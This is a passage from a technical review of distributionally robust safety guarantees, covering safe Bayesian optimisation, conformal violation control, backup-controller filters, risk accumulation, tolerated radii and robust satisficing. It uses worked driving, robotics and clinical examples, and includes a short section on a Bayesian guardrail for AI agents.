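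This is the scenario approach again, applied to noise instead of environments. In the experiments, the probability that a real error exceeds its bound is at most 0.1, with 0.999 confidence that this holds at every trial. If the engineer measures one quantity, this guarantee requires 71 simulated errors at the first trial and 171 at the 200th.

With uniform noise, the method performed about as well as a standard version of SafeOpt. In another test, the noise had heavy tails and grew with the parameter a, and the standard version ran unsafe trials while the new method did not. But the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.22 times |a|, while the standard version was set to assume 0.00001. The test therefore shows the danger of badly understating the noise, but provides little evidence about heavy tails in particular. In a simulation of a Franka Emika robot arm with two controller settings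 to tune, the new method ran 200 trials, all of them safe.

The stated guarantee seems stronger than the proof supports. The proof assumes that all the error bounds hold at once with probability 0.9, but if each error may exceed its bound with probability 0.1, an average of 20 errors could do so in 200 trials. The intervals can still hold despite a few large errors, because they depend on the combined size of all the errors. A cautious engineer could still limit each error's probability of exceeding its bound to 0.1/200. The batch at the 200th trial would then grow to about 36,000 simulated errors, which a computer can usually draw in an instant.

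The method has no ambiguity set, so it relies on the simulated noise being right. A type-∞ Wasserstein set would be easy to add. If real errors differ from simulated ones by at most r, the engineer would add r to each bound.

### Limiting how often trials fail

*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, da Silva and Jensen, 2026) allows some unsafe trials but limits the share of trials that are unsafe. In its main example, doctors try new treatments on one patient after another. A treatment counts as safe for a patient if the outcome is no more than a set amount worse than it would have been under the standard treatment.

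Nobody observes how that patient would have done on the standard treatment, so the method uses *conformal prediction* to estimate an upper limit on that outcome. It compares a model's predictions with the results of past patients and adds a high quantile of the errors to the prediction for the new patient. If past and new patients come from the same population, the true outcome falls at or below the limit with a chosen probability, such as 0.99, even if the model is poor.

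A feedback rule by Zhang and co-authors then sets the multiplier b. In the experiments, each detected violation adds almost 0.2 to a running total, and each safe trial subtracts a little. When the total is 0, b is 0 and the algorithm uses only the predicted mean. When the total is 0.95, b is 1.96. When it reaches 1, b is infinite and the algorithm must choose from actions already known to be safe.

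The rule becomes cautious only after something has gone wrong. If the allowed violation rate is 10 per cent, ten patients in 100 may do worse than the tolerance permits. Avery and colleagues themselves say that controlling this rate is not enough for most high-risk uses, such as medicine.

The method also allows for a change in population. If the new hospital serves older patients than the one that supplied the records, the method gives older patients in the records more weight. The guarantee then holds only if the weights are correct and patients with the same characteristics respond alike in both hospitals. An engineer who uses an ambiguity set instead does not have to know the direction of the shift, but she has to guard against every shift of a given size. If she can measure the ages of the new patients, reweighting should reduce performance less.

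The experiments used a chemical-reaction simulator, film ratings and artificial data, with ten random seeds for each setting. The method kept violations below 10 per cent, while an ordinary search without constraints went far above that level. In another test, the population changed suddenly during the run. The violation rate stayed below the limit when the method used correct new weights, but the guarantee failed when it ignored an early change. For gradual drift, the method uses the standard treatment on every second trial to keep the records current, so only half the trials test anything new.

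### Handing over to a backup controller

A vehicle in service may have only a fraction of a second to decide on its next move, too little for most worst-case optimisation. Cherenson, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties*, reduce the decision to one number. Their vehicle has a fast controller with no safety guarantee and a *backup controller*, which can take it to a region where it is likely to stay safe, such as a slow orbit away from obstacles. The action x is the time at which the backup takes over. A *safety filter* picks the latest time that passes the worst-case test, in four steps:

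1. For each candidate handover time, simulate N journeys with disturbances drawn from the reference distribution.
2. Find the smallest clearance in each journey, and count the journey as a failure if this is no more than L·r. Here L limits how much the clearance can change per unit change in the disturbances. The same margin applies to reaching the backup's safe region.
3. From the number of failures, calculate an upper confidence limit on their probability.
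4. Choose the latest handover time whose limit is within the allowed failure probability. If none passes, keep the previous choice.

The ambiguity set uses the type-∞ Wasserstein distance, so an adversary can shift each sequence of disturbances by at most r. This reduces the clearance by at most L·r. A journey with clearance greater than L·r cannot fail after any permitted shift, so the filter doesn't have to search for the worst distribution.

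The allowed failure probability has to cover both the journey to the safe region and the backup. If the overall failure probability can be at most 0.10 and the backup eventually fails with probability 0.05, the journey can fail with probability at most 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. With 1,000 simulated journeys, 50 candidate handover times and a confidence of 0.9, a handover time passes if at most about 33 journeys fail.

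The guarantee holds only if the backup works as stated, L is valid and the true distribution lies inside the set. The last condition is strict under the type-∞ distance, because it fails if even one kind of gust, however rare, lies more than r from everything in the reference distribution. The radius also applies to the whole sequence of disturbances, so if distance is Euclidean, an error of 0.01 at each of 100 steps gives a total distance of 0.1.

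Cherenson and colleagues first simulated a simple vehicle that cannot stop and has to steer around two obstacles. They built the reference distribution by moving each sample of the true noise by r, which guaranteed that the set contained the true distribution. With the filter, 24 of 25 runs were safe. With four other methods, between one and seven runs were safe, although for two of these the researchers also counted a run as unsafe if the solver found no solution. The filter took about 20 milliseconds per decision, compared with 7.3 seconds for a planner based on Wasserstein sets.

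They then tested a racing car and a fighter jet in 50 runs per setting:

| System | Safe runs without the filter | Safe runs with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Racing car, normally distributed disturbances | 92% | 94% |
| Racing car, disturbances based on recorded laps | 76% | 92% |
| F-16 in a narrow canyon | 40% | 88% |

The car's average speed fell by less than 2 per cent and the jet's by 3 per cent. However, the researchers designed both backups by hand and did not verify them, so the theory covers only the simulated horizon. That horizon is half a second for the car, which travels about 26 metres in that time, and about 3.3 seconds for the jet. The improvement in the table is good evidence that the filter helps, but a guarantee over such short horizons does not rule out the vehicle reaching a state from which it cannot recover.

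### A radius from the controller's own guarantee

An engineer can record the movements of many other vehicles, but at each moment she sees her own vehicle in only one state, which is not enough to estimate that state's distribution. *Distributionally Robust Planning with L1 Adaptive Control* (Hakobyan, Nazarians and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses control theory to set the part of the radius that accounts for her own vehicle.

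An *L1 adaptive controller* compares the vehicle's motion with a prediction, estimates the disturbance that would explain the difference, and counteracts its slower components. An existing theorem shows that the distribution of the true state then stays within a known Wasserstein distance r₁ of the distribution predicted by a simple model. A second radius, r₂, accounts for uncertainty about the obstacles and is estimated from samples. The planner uses the sum r₁ + r₂, in which only r₂ depends on the amount of data.

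To check a plan, the planner samples future positions of the vehicle and the obstacles, then applies the test for Wasserstein sets from the second section. If the Wasserstein distance is of order 2, the test uses squared distances and a squared radius. The experiments used 40 samples and an allowed failure probability of 0.05, so the test depends on the two samples nearest to a collision. If both are equally close, each must be at least 4.5 times the radius from a collision under order 2, or 0.18 units for a radius of 0.04. An allowed failure probability of 0.001 would raise that factor to 32, and 40 samples would be far too few to check a probability that small.

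The theorem limits the collision probability at each planning time, with a confidence that depends on the obstacle data. It applies only if the planner has found a valid plan, and the planner is not guaranteed to find one at the next planning time. It also assumes that the obstacles do not react to the vehicle and that the unknown forces act through the same channels as the controls, so the controller can counteract them.

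Hakobyan and colleagues simulated a robot following four paths among moving obstacles and ran each path 100 times. A run failed if the robot collided with an obstacle, the planning problem had no solution or the computation broke down numerically.

| Path | Failures without the adaptive controller | Failures with it |
|---|---|---|
| Figure-eight | 24% | 0% |
| Circle | 86% | 0% |
| Lissajous curve | 8% | 0% |
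| Spiral | 44% | 1% |

The paper claims that the method eliminated failures on all four paths, but one failure occurred on the spiral. Even zero failures in 100 runs would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 3 per cent. The researchers started from the certified radii but then tuned them to balance caution against performance, so the results support the combination of planner and controller more than they support the certificate.

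### How risk adds up over time

If each of H uses fails with probability at most p, the probability of at least one failure is at most H·p, even if the uses depend on one another. If the limit p holds for each use whatever happened before, the bound tightens to 1 − (1 − p)^H. When each drive must be safe with probability at least 0.9, the probability of a failure in ten drives can be as high as 65 per cent under this tighter bound. A 95 per cent chance of 100 drives without a failure requires a failure probability of about 0.0005 per drive.

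Systems that keep renewing their certificates add up risk in a less obvious way. A certificate from the safety filter covers the vehicle's whole future, provided that the backup is sound and takes over at the certified time. But the filter issues a new certificate at the next step and usually postpones the handover. The vehicle can therefore approach an obstacle under a series of certificates, each of which permits the full failure probability. Cherenson and colleagues point out that their theorem covers each certificate separately. Their test of different allowed failure probabilities, with 25 runs each, shows the effect:

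| Allowed failure probability per certificate | Runs that failed | Share of time under the backup |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 of 25 | 100% |
| 0.05 | 3 of 25 | 22% |
| 0.10 | 5 of 25 | 26% |
| 0.50 | 22 of 25 | 32% |

With only 25 runs, chance could explain the second and third rows. It is very unlikely to explain the last row, because if each run failed with probability 0.5, 22 or more failures would occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 such tests.

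In the first row, the vehicle spent all its time under the backup and never reached its goal, because no handover time could pass with these settings. Even with no failures in 1,000 simulated journeys to the safe region, the upper confidence limit on the failure probability was 0.0085, above the permitted 0.005. The filter would have needed about 1,700 simulated journeys for any handover time to pass.

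An engineer can divide the allowed failure probability and the error allowance δ among the certificates. Suppose the mission has 100 steps and 50 candidate times, each allowance totals 0.1, and the backup never fails. Each certificate then gets 0.001 from each total, and a handover time passes only after about 10,800 journeys without a failure. If the mission has no fixed end, the shares must shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite. With shares proportional to 1/t², the 100th certificate would need more than a million journeys per candidate. Most of this increase comes from dividing the failure probability, since extra confidence requires relatively few additional journeys, as in the scenario approach.

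*Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (Lee, Han and Chung, 2026) builds the division into its method, which has no ambiguity set. In the application, a car follows another whose acceleration is random. The safety function is twice the amount by which the gap exceeds 20 metres, plus the lead car's speed minus the follower's, and it must not become negative. The controller limits the follower's acceleration so that the function stays positive unless the lead car brakes harder than q, a high quantile of 10,000 recorded values of its braking.

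The car must stay safe over ten steps with probability 0.8, so each step may fail with probability 1 − 0.8^(1/10), or about 0.022. The matching quantile of the records, q, is 1.56 m/s². An estimated quantile is about as likely to be too low as too high. Raising the level to allow for this sampling error increases q to 2.10 m/s² and reduces the failure probability per step to about 0.008.

In 10,000 simulated trials, each with new records, the corrected bound met the safety target in 99.97 per cent of trials and the uncorrected one in 52.23 per cent. The required confidence was 85 per cent. A controller that allowed for the hardest possible braking would need a bound of 8 m/s², so the corrected method lets the car accelerate by 5.9 m/s² more in the same situation.

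Each step lasts a hundredth of a second, so the guarantee covers a tenth of a second. An hour has 360,000 steps, and a 95 per cent chance of staying safe throughout requires a failure probability of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ per step. Lee and colleagues' correction would then need more than 300 trillion records. Many of these records are unnecessary, because the correction divides δ among the steps even though the bound comes from one set of records and is either high enough at every step or too low at all of them. If the engineer leaves δ undivided and sets q to the hardest braking in the records, about 13 million independent records are enough for 85 per cent confidence.

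A car that records the acceleration of the car ahead 100 times a second collects 13 million values in 37 hours. But a driver who brakes now will probably still be braking a hundredth of a second later, so those values are far from independent. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover this dependence or a change in driving style. An ambiguity set could cover a change in driving style. If braking may be up to r harder than in the records, the engineer adds r to q. If any level of braking may be up to twice as likely, she halves the allowed failure probability per step. For Lee and colleagues' simulated distribution, this raises the uncorrected bound from 1.56 to 1.91 m/s².

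### A cautious bound for AI agents

It may be impossible to name a single reference distribution for an AI agent that acts in many kinds of situation. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Yoshua Bengio and co-authors, 2024) instead uses a list of competing theories of the world, each giving a probability of harm for every action. Observations make some theories more probable and others less. The proposed guardrail blocks an action if it finds a still-plausible theory that predicts too high a risk of harm. The plausible theories have the same role as an ambiguity set.

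Slightly simplified, the bound relies on data rarely making the true theory much less probable. If the true theory starts with probability π, then with probability at least 1−δ its updated probability never falls below δπ, however long the agent runs. For each action, the guardrail therefore takes the highest risk of harm under any theory whose current probability is at least δπ. With probability at least 1−δ, no action's true risk exceeds its figure. Unlike the safety filter's δ, this one covers all times at once, so the engineer does not have to divide it, but the risks of the individual actions still add up.

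The true theory has to be on the list. The engineer also needs a lower limit on π, a way to calculate the updated probabilities, and a definition of harm that works under every theory. If π is 0.001 and δ is 0.05, the guardrail keeps theories with a probability as low as 0.00005. A single far-fetched theory at that level would stop the agent from doing anything if every action were dangerous under it.

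## What if nobody can say how large the ambiguity set should be?

Suppose the driver certifies the medium speed setting with an L1 radius of 0.06, and the next winter brings ice on 12 per cent of days instead of 5. Moving seven percentage points of probability to ice is an L1 change of 0.14, so the true distribution lies outside her set, and the setting fails more often than she allowed. A radius of 0.15 would have covered that winter, but it would also have ruled out the medium setting in mild winters. More records would not settle the choice of radius, because she cannot tell from them how much the climate will change.

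The difficulty is greater when the reference comes from a machine learning forecast. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (Kurtz and van Parys, 2026) describes predictions that are usually accurate but whose provable error bound is far larger than their typical error. A radius large enough to cover the provable bound makes the guarantee too weak to be useful, but a radius based on the typical error may exclude the truth.

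### How much change an action tolerates

The driver can instead fix the required level and ask how far the distribution may move before an action misses it. For an action that fails in at least one environment, the L1 formula from the second section gives the answer directly. The action passes if p₀(S) − r/2 > α, which means

r < 2(p₀(S) − α)

The right-hand side is the *largest tolerated radius*. For the medium setting it is 2(0.95 − 0.90) = 0.10, so the setting passes at any radius below 0.10. The slow setting never fails, so it passes at any radius. The fast setting misses the requirement even under the reference distribution, so the formula gives a negative value, −0.10.

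A setting with a tolerated radius of 0.10 also meets the safety threshold in the worst case over every smaller L1 set. A reader who thinks conditions could differ from the records by up to 0.06 can accept the medium setting, and one who thinks 0.15 is possible can reject it. If the engineer is still learning g, she can count undecided environments as failures. The medium setting then has a guaranteed p₀(S) of only 0.85 before the wet-road test, and it tolerates no deviation from the records. Once it passes that test, its tolerated radius is 0.10.

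If the same calculation uses other distances, the medium setting tolerates a likelihood ratio just under 2, a Kullback–Leibler radius of about 0.021, or a Wasserstein radius of 0.05 if neighbouring road states are one unit apart. All three correspond to ice on 10 per cent of days, twice its recorded frequency. A road engineer can judge whether that is likely without knowing what an L1 distance is.

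Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, define the *stability* of a system as the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence that raises its average cost to a chosen threshold. If the cost is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, this is the 0.021 above. They argue that analysts find it easier to name a tolerable loss than a plausible shift. They compare their approach with the finding that smoking causes lung cancer, which was credible because an unrecorded factor would have needed an unrealistically strong effect to explain it away. In one of their examples, two models that predict healthcare use had almost the same average accuracy on data from 2015, so comparing those averages could not have warned the analyst that the models' accuracy would diverge sharply in later years.

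Stability is harder to estimate when the threshold is far from normal performance. If costs follow an exponential distribution with mean 1 and the threshold is 2, the error shrinks like 1/√n, so halving the error takes about four times as much data. If the threshold is 4, halving the error takes about 16 times as much data, even at the best rate that Namkoong and colleagues prove possible. Failure indicators avoid this problem because they cannot exceed 1, but if no recorded environment causes a failure, the Kullback–Leibler estimate of stability is infinite.

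*Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (2024) considers changes to the records' values as well as their weights, and looks for the smallest combined change that produces a given error rate. In one small example, a classifier has an error rate of 1 per cent, and the method shows the distribution that raises it to 30 per cent. An engineer can inspect that distribution and decide whether anything like it could happen.

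### What each increment of robustness costs

The driver can plot the best certified action against the radius to see how much she gives up for robustness. Suppose she can choose any speed, the lowest gaps from the previous section's tests at 40 km/h are exact, and each extra km/h shortens the gap by 0.4 metres. Braking then fails on ice from 42.5 km/h, on wet roads from 50 km/h and on damp roads from 55 km/h.

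| L1 radius | Speed limit for α = 0.9 | Speed limit for α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | 50 km/h | 55 km/h |
| From 0.10 to just below 0.30 | 42.5 km/h | 50 km/h |
| 0.30 or more | 42.5 km/h | 42.5 km/h |

(She has to stay below the limit in each case.) With α = 0.9, her speed drops only once, by 7.5 km/h, at a radius of 0.10. She does not have to choose between radii of 0.02 and 0.09, because they lead to the same speed, and once she has slowed to below 42.5 km/h, she can guard against larger shifts without slowing further. With the plot, she therefore only has to judge whether the distribution could shift by 0.10 or more, which is easier than choosing an exact radius.

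A military planning study, *Posture and Sustainment Optimization Under Adversarial Uncertainty* (2026), finds a similar pattern. Radii below 0.2 left the ranking of plans unchanged, radii between 0.3 and 0.5 improved robustness by 18 percentage points, and larger radii added little for their cost. The study reports the cost of the improvement as 2 to 7 per cent in one finding and 10.7 per cent in another, perhaps because the two figures measure different things. The overall pattern across radii is probably more reliable than either cost figure.

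When the curve is smooth, its slope gives the price of a slightly larger radius. Zhao, Jiang and Qi (2026), in *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making*, study decisions based on a single forecast, with uncertainty only in the objective. Their sets contain possible outcomes instead of distributions, and a *score* measures how far an outcome lies from the forecast. They compare two problems:

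- minimise the highest cost among all outcomes within a given score radius
- name a target cost, and minimise the constant k for which the cost never exceeds the target by more than k times the score

Under convexity and duality conditions, both problems produce the same family of decisions. At matching settings, k equals the increase in worst-case cost per unit of radius. As reliability increases, the worst-case cost rises at a rate of k divided by the density of past scores at that radius. In the tail, where past scores are sparse, each extra percentage point of reliability requires a larger increase in the radius.

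### A target without a radius

The second of those problems is a form of *robust satisficing*. Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing" in the 1950s for choosing an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. In *Robust Bayesian Satisficing*, Saday, Yıldırım and Tekin (2023) apply the idea to an unknown reward f(x, w) that an algorithm learns from noisy trials. In each trial, the algorithm receives a reference distribution p₀ and picks an action, and w is then drawn from a true distribution that may differ from p₀.

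The user supplies a target τ for the expected reward. The *fragility* k(x) of an action is the smallest k ≥ 0 for which

E_p[f(x, w)] ≥ τ − k · d(p, p₀) for every distribution p

An action that misses the target under the reference distribution has infinite fragility, because the distance is zero and no k can make up the shortfall. An action that meets the target in every environment has zero fragility. The algorithm, RoBOS, calculates fragility from the upper ends of its intervals for f and tests the action with the lowest fragility. It measures distance by the maximum mean discrepancy, as Kirschner and colleagues do.

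If the reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the expected reward is the success probability. With a target of 0.9 and the L1 distance, the slow setting has a fragility of 0 and the fast one has infinite fragility. For the medium setting, the ratio of shortfall to shift is highest when every day is icy. The shift is then 1.9 and the shortfall is 0.9, so the fragility is k = 0.9/1.9 ≈ 0.47.

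| L1 shift | Worst-case success probability of the medium setting | Guarantee from its fragility | Guarantee from its largest tolerated radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.925 | 0.876 | above 0.9 |
| 0.15 | 0.875 | 0.829 | none |
| 1.00 | 0.450 | 0.426 | none |

The fragility gives a guarantee for every shift, but that guarantee is below 0.9 for any nonzero shift. The tolerated radius keeps the full 0.9 guarantee for shifts up to a limit and gives no guarantee beyond it. When g is known, the worst-case curve in the second column is more informative than either and no harder to calculate.

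Saday and colleagues measure the algorithm's performance by two kinds of regret. *Lenient regret* adds up, over all trials, the amount by which the true expected reward falls short of τ. *Robust satisficing regret* first lowers the target in each trial by the lowest achievable fragility times the actual shift, and counts only shortfalls below that. With probability at least 1−δ, the second kind is at most

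4b_T √( T(2κ_T + 2 ln(12/δ)) )

after T trials, where b_T is the interval multiplier and κ_T the maximum information gain. This bound does not depend on how far the distribution shifts. The bound on lenient regret has the same first term plus a constant times the sum of all the shifts. As in the bounds of Kirschner and colleagues, the second term grows in proportion to T if the shift stays the same size, and much more slowly if the reference comes from past observations of a fixed distribution. In the first case the algorithm may keep missing the target by the same amount.

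The first bound holds for any shift because the benchmark falls as the shift grows. An algorithm can therefore have zero robust satisficing regret and still miss the original target badly. Both bounds also require the target to be achievable under the reference distribution.

### What happens when the radius is wrong

Saday and colleagues compared RoBOS with an earlier worst-case method by Kirschner and colleagues, which maximises the worst-case average over an ambiguity set of a given radius. They set that radius to the true size of the shift, a third of it, and three times it. In an artificial problem where only one action met the target, RoBOS and the worst-case method with the correct radius both found that action. With either wrong radius, the worst-case method settled on another action and missed the target by a steady amount.

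Misjudging the target τ can also reduce the reward. When the researchers varied τ, low targets led RoBOS to choose a more robust action with a lower reward. The artificial problem also suits RoBOS, because its target was just high enough to leave only one acceptable action.

A second test used a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. The action is the insulin dose, and the environment is the amount of carbohydrate in a meal, which patients often misjudge. The reward is minus the distance between blood glucose and 112.5 mg/dl, so the target of −10 is met when glucose is between 102.5 and 122.5 mg/dl. The worst-case method did better than RoBOS when it knew the exact shift in every trial, but worse when its radius was too small or too large. The researchers conclude that a well-estimated radius helps, particularly in maximising total reward.

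A follow-up paper, *Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (Saday, Yıldırım and Tekin, 2025), studies an adversary that changes the chosen action. One of its algorithms minimises fragility, now measured per unit of change in the action. Another maximises the *critical radius*, the largest change in the action under which the reward still reaches τ, which is analogous to the largest tolerated radius. A third guarantees a reward of at least τ − (k·d)^p, where d is the size of the change. It reduces to the first at p = 1 and approaches the second as p grows, so a larger p protects better against small changes and worse against large ones.

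For the fragility method, lenient regret again includes a term proportional to the total of the adversary's changes. No algorithm can avoid this term in general. For example, if the reward is x on the interval from 0 to 1, the target is 1 and the adversary always subtracts 0.1, every algorithm misses the target by at least 0.1 each time. The critical-radius method avoids the term only if the adversary's changes never exceed the largest critical radius of any action.

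They averaged their experiments over 100 runs and used an older worst-case method, STABLEOPT, for comparison:

| Test | Critical-radius method | Fragility method | STABLEOPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, change within the critical radius | consistently meets the target | sometimes misses, but beats STABLEOPT with a wrong radius | does poorly with a wrong radius |
| Artificial, change beyond it | keeps missing | keeps missing | keeps missing |
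| Insulin | beats STABLEOPT with a wrong radius | beats STABLEOPT with a wrong radius | best with the correct radius |
| Inverted pendulum | best, even against the correct radius | keeps missing, but can beat STABLEOPT with a wrong radius | worse than the critical-radius method |

In the second row, a version with p = 2 had the least regret. The pendulum result is somewhat surprising, because a worst-case method with the correct radius should also reach any achievable target eventually. The difference may be due to how quickly each method learned.

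### Is a target really easier to justify?

Robust satisficing needs no radius, but it still needs a reference distribution and a way to measure distance from it. Its guarantee for the true distribution is also limited, because the guaranteed reward depends on how far the true distribution has shifted from the reference, and nobody knows that distance. Turning the fragility into a fixed guaranteed level requires an upper limit on the shift, which is a radius.

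Kurtz and van Parys prove that, under convexity and some technical conditions, at least one optimal satisficing action is also the best worst-case action at some radius. In their example, a company places a hub to minimise the average squared distance to its customers. A target cost 4 per cent above the lowest cost under the reference distribution leads to the same location as a Wasserstein radius of 0.1, so choosing that target in effect also chooses the radius. If customers could be arbitrarily far away, no finite k would work and the satisficing problem would have no solution. This difficulty doesn't arise for a success probability under the L1 distance, because shifting the distribution by d lowers the probability by at most d/2.

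An action can also meet a target for the average and still fail often, as the two brake designs in the section on the best safe action showed. A patient could meet the glucose target of −10 by being at exactly the desired level after three meals in four and 40 mg/dl away from it after the fourth. The clinician would have to limit the average deviation to 0.4 mg/dl to guarantee, from the average alone, a deviation below 40 mg/dl after 99 per cent of meals.

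Kurtz and van Parys's alternative has the same weakness if the engineer applies it to an average. At every radius, it compares an action's worst-case result with the best achievable one, and it chooses the action whose largest gap is smallest. For the same two brake designs, the uneven design's worst-case average is at most 1.5 metres below that of the steady design, which always leaves 2 metres, at any radius. When the radius is zero, the steady design's average is 5.7 metres lower than the uneven design's. The rule therefore picks the uneven design, which fails on 15 per cent of drives even under the reference distribution.

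### Which statement to ask for

A regulator approving or rejecting products needs a fixed success probability over a stated set, with the same distance and radius for every applicant. If applicants could choose their own radius, each could pick one just below the radius at which its product fails. When no radius is defensible, the regulator can ask for the largest shift each product tolerates, stated in physical terms such as "ice on fewer than 10 per cent of days", and decide whether that is enough.

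She may also want more than one level. Kurtz and van Parys report that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires probability assessments at three levels, and that NASA encourages a whole curve. A plot of G(x) against the radius would serve a similar purpose by showing whether performance declines slowly or collapses just beyond the certified set.

Robust satisficing suits an engineer or clinician who knows what average result is acceptable, has little idea how wrong the reference is, and can live with a shortfall that grows with the error. If every failure is serious, the tolerated radius is more useful, because it shows how wrong the reference can be before the required level is no longer guaranteed. Approval based on this radius should come with monitoring, although monitoring is slow. Over 20 independent days, the chance of at least two icy days is 26 per cent if the probability of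 ice is still the recorded 0.05, and 61 per cent if it has already risen to 0.10.
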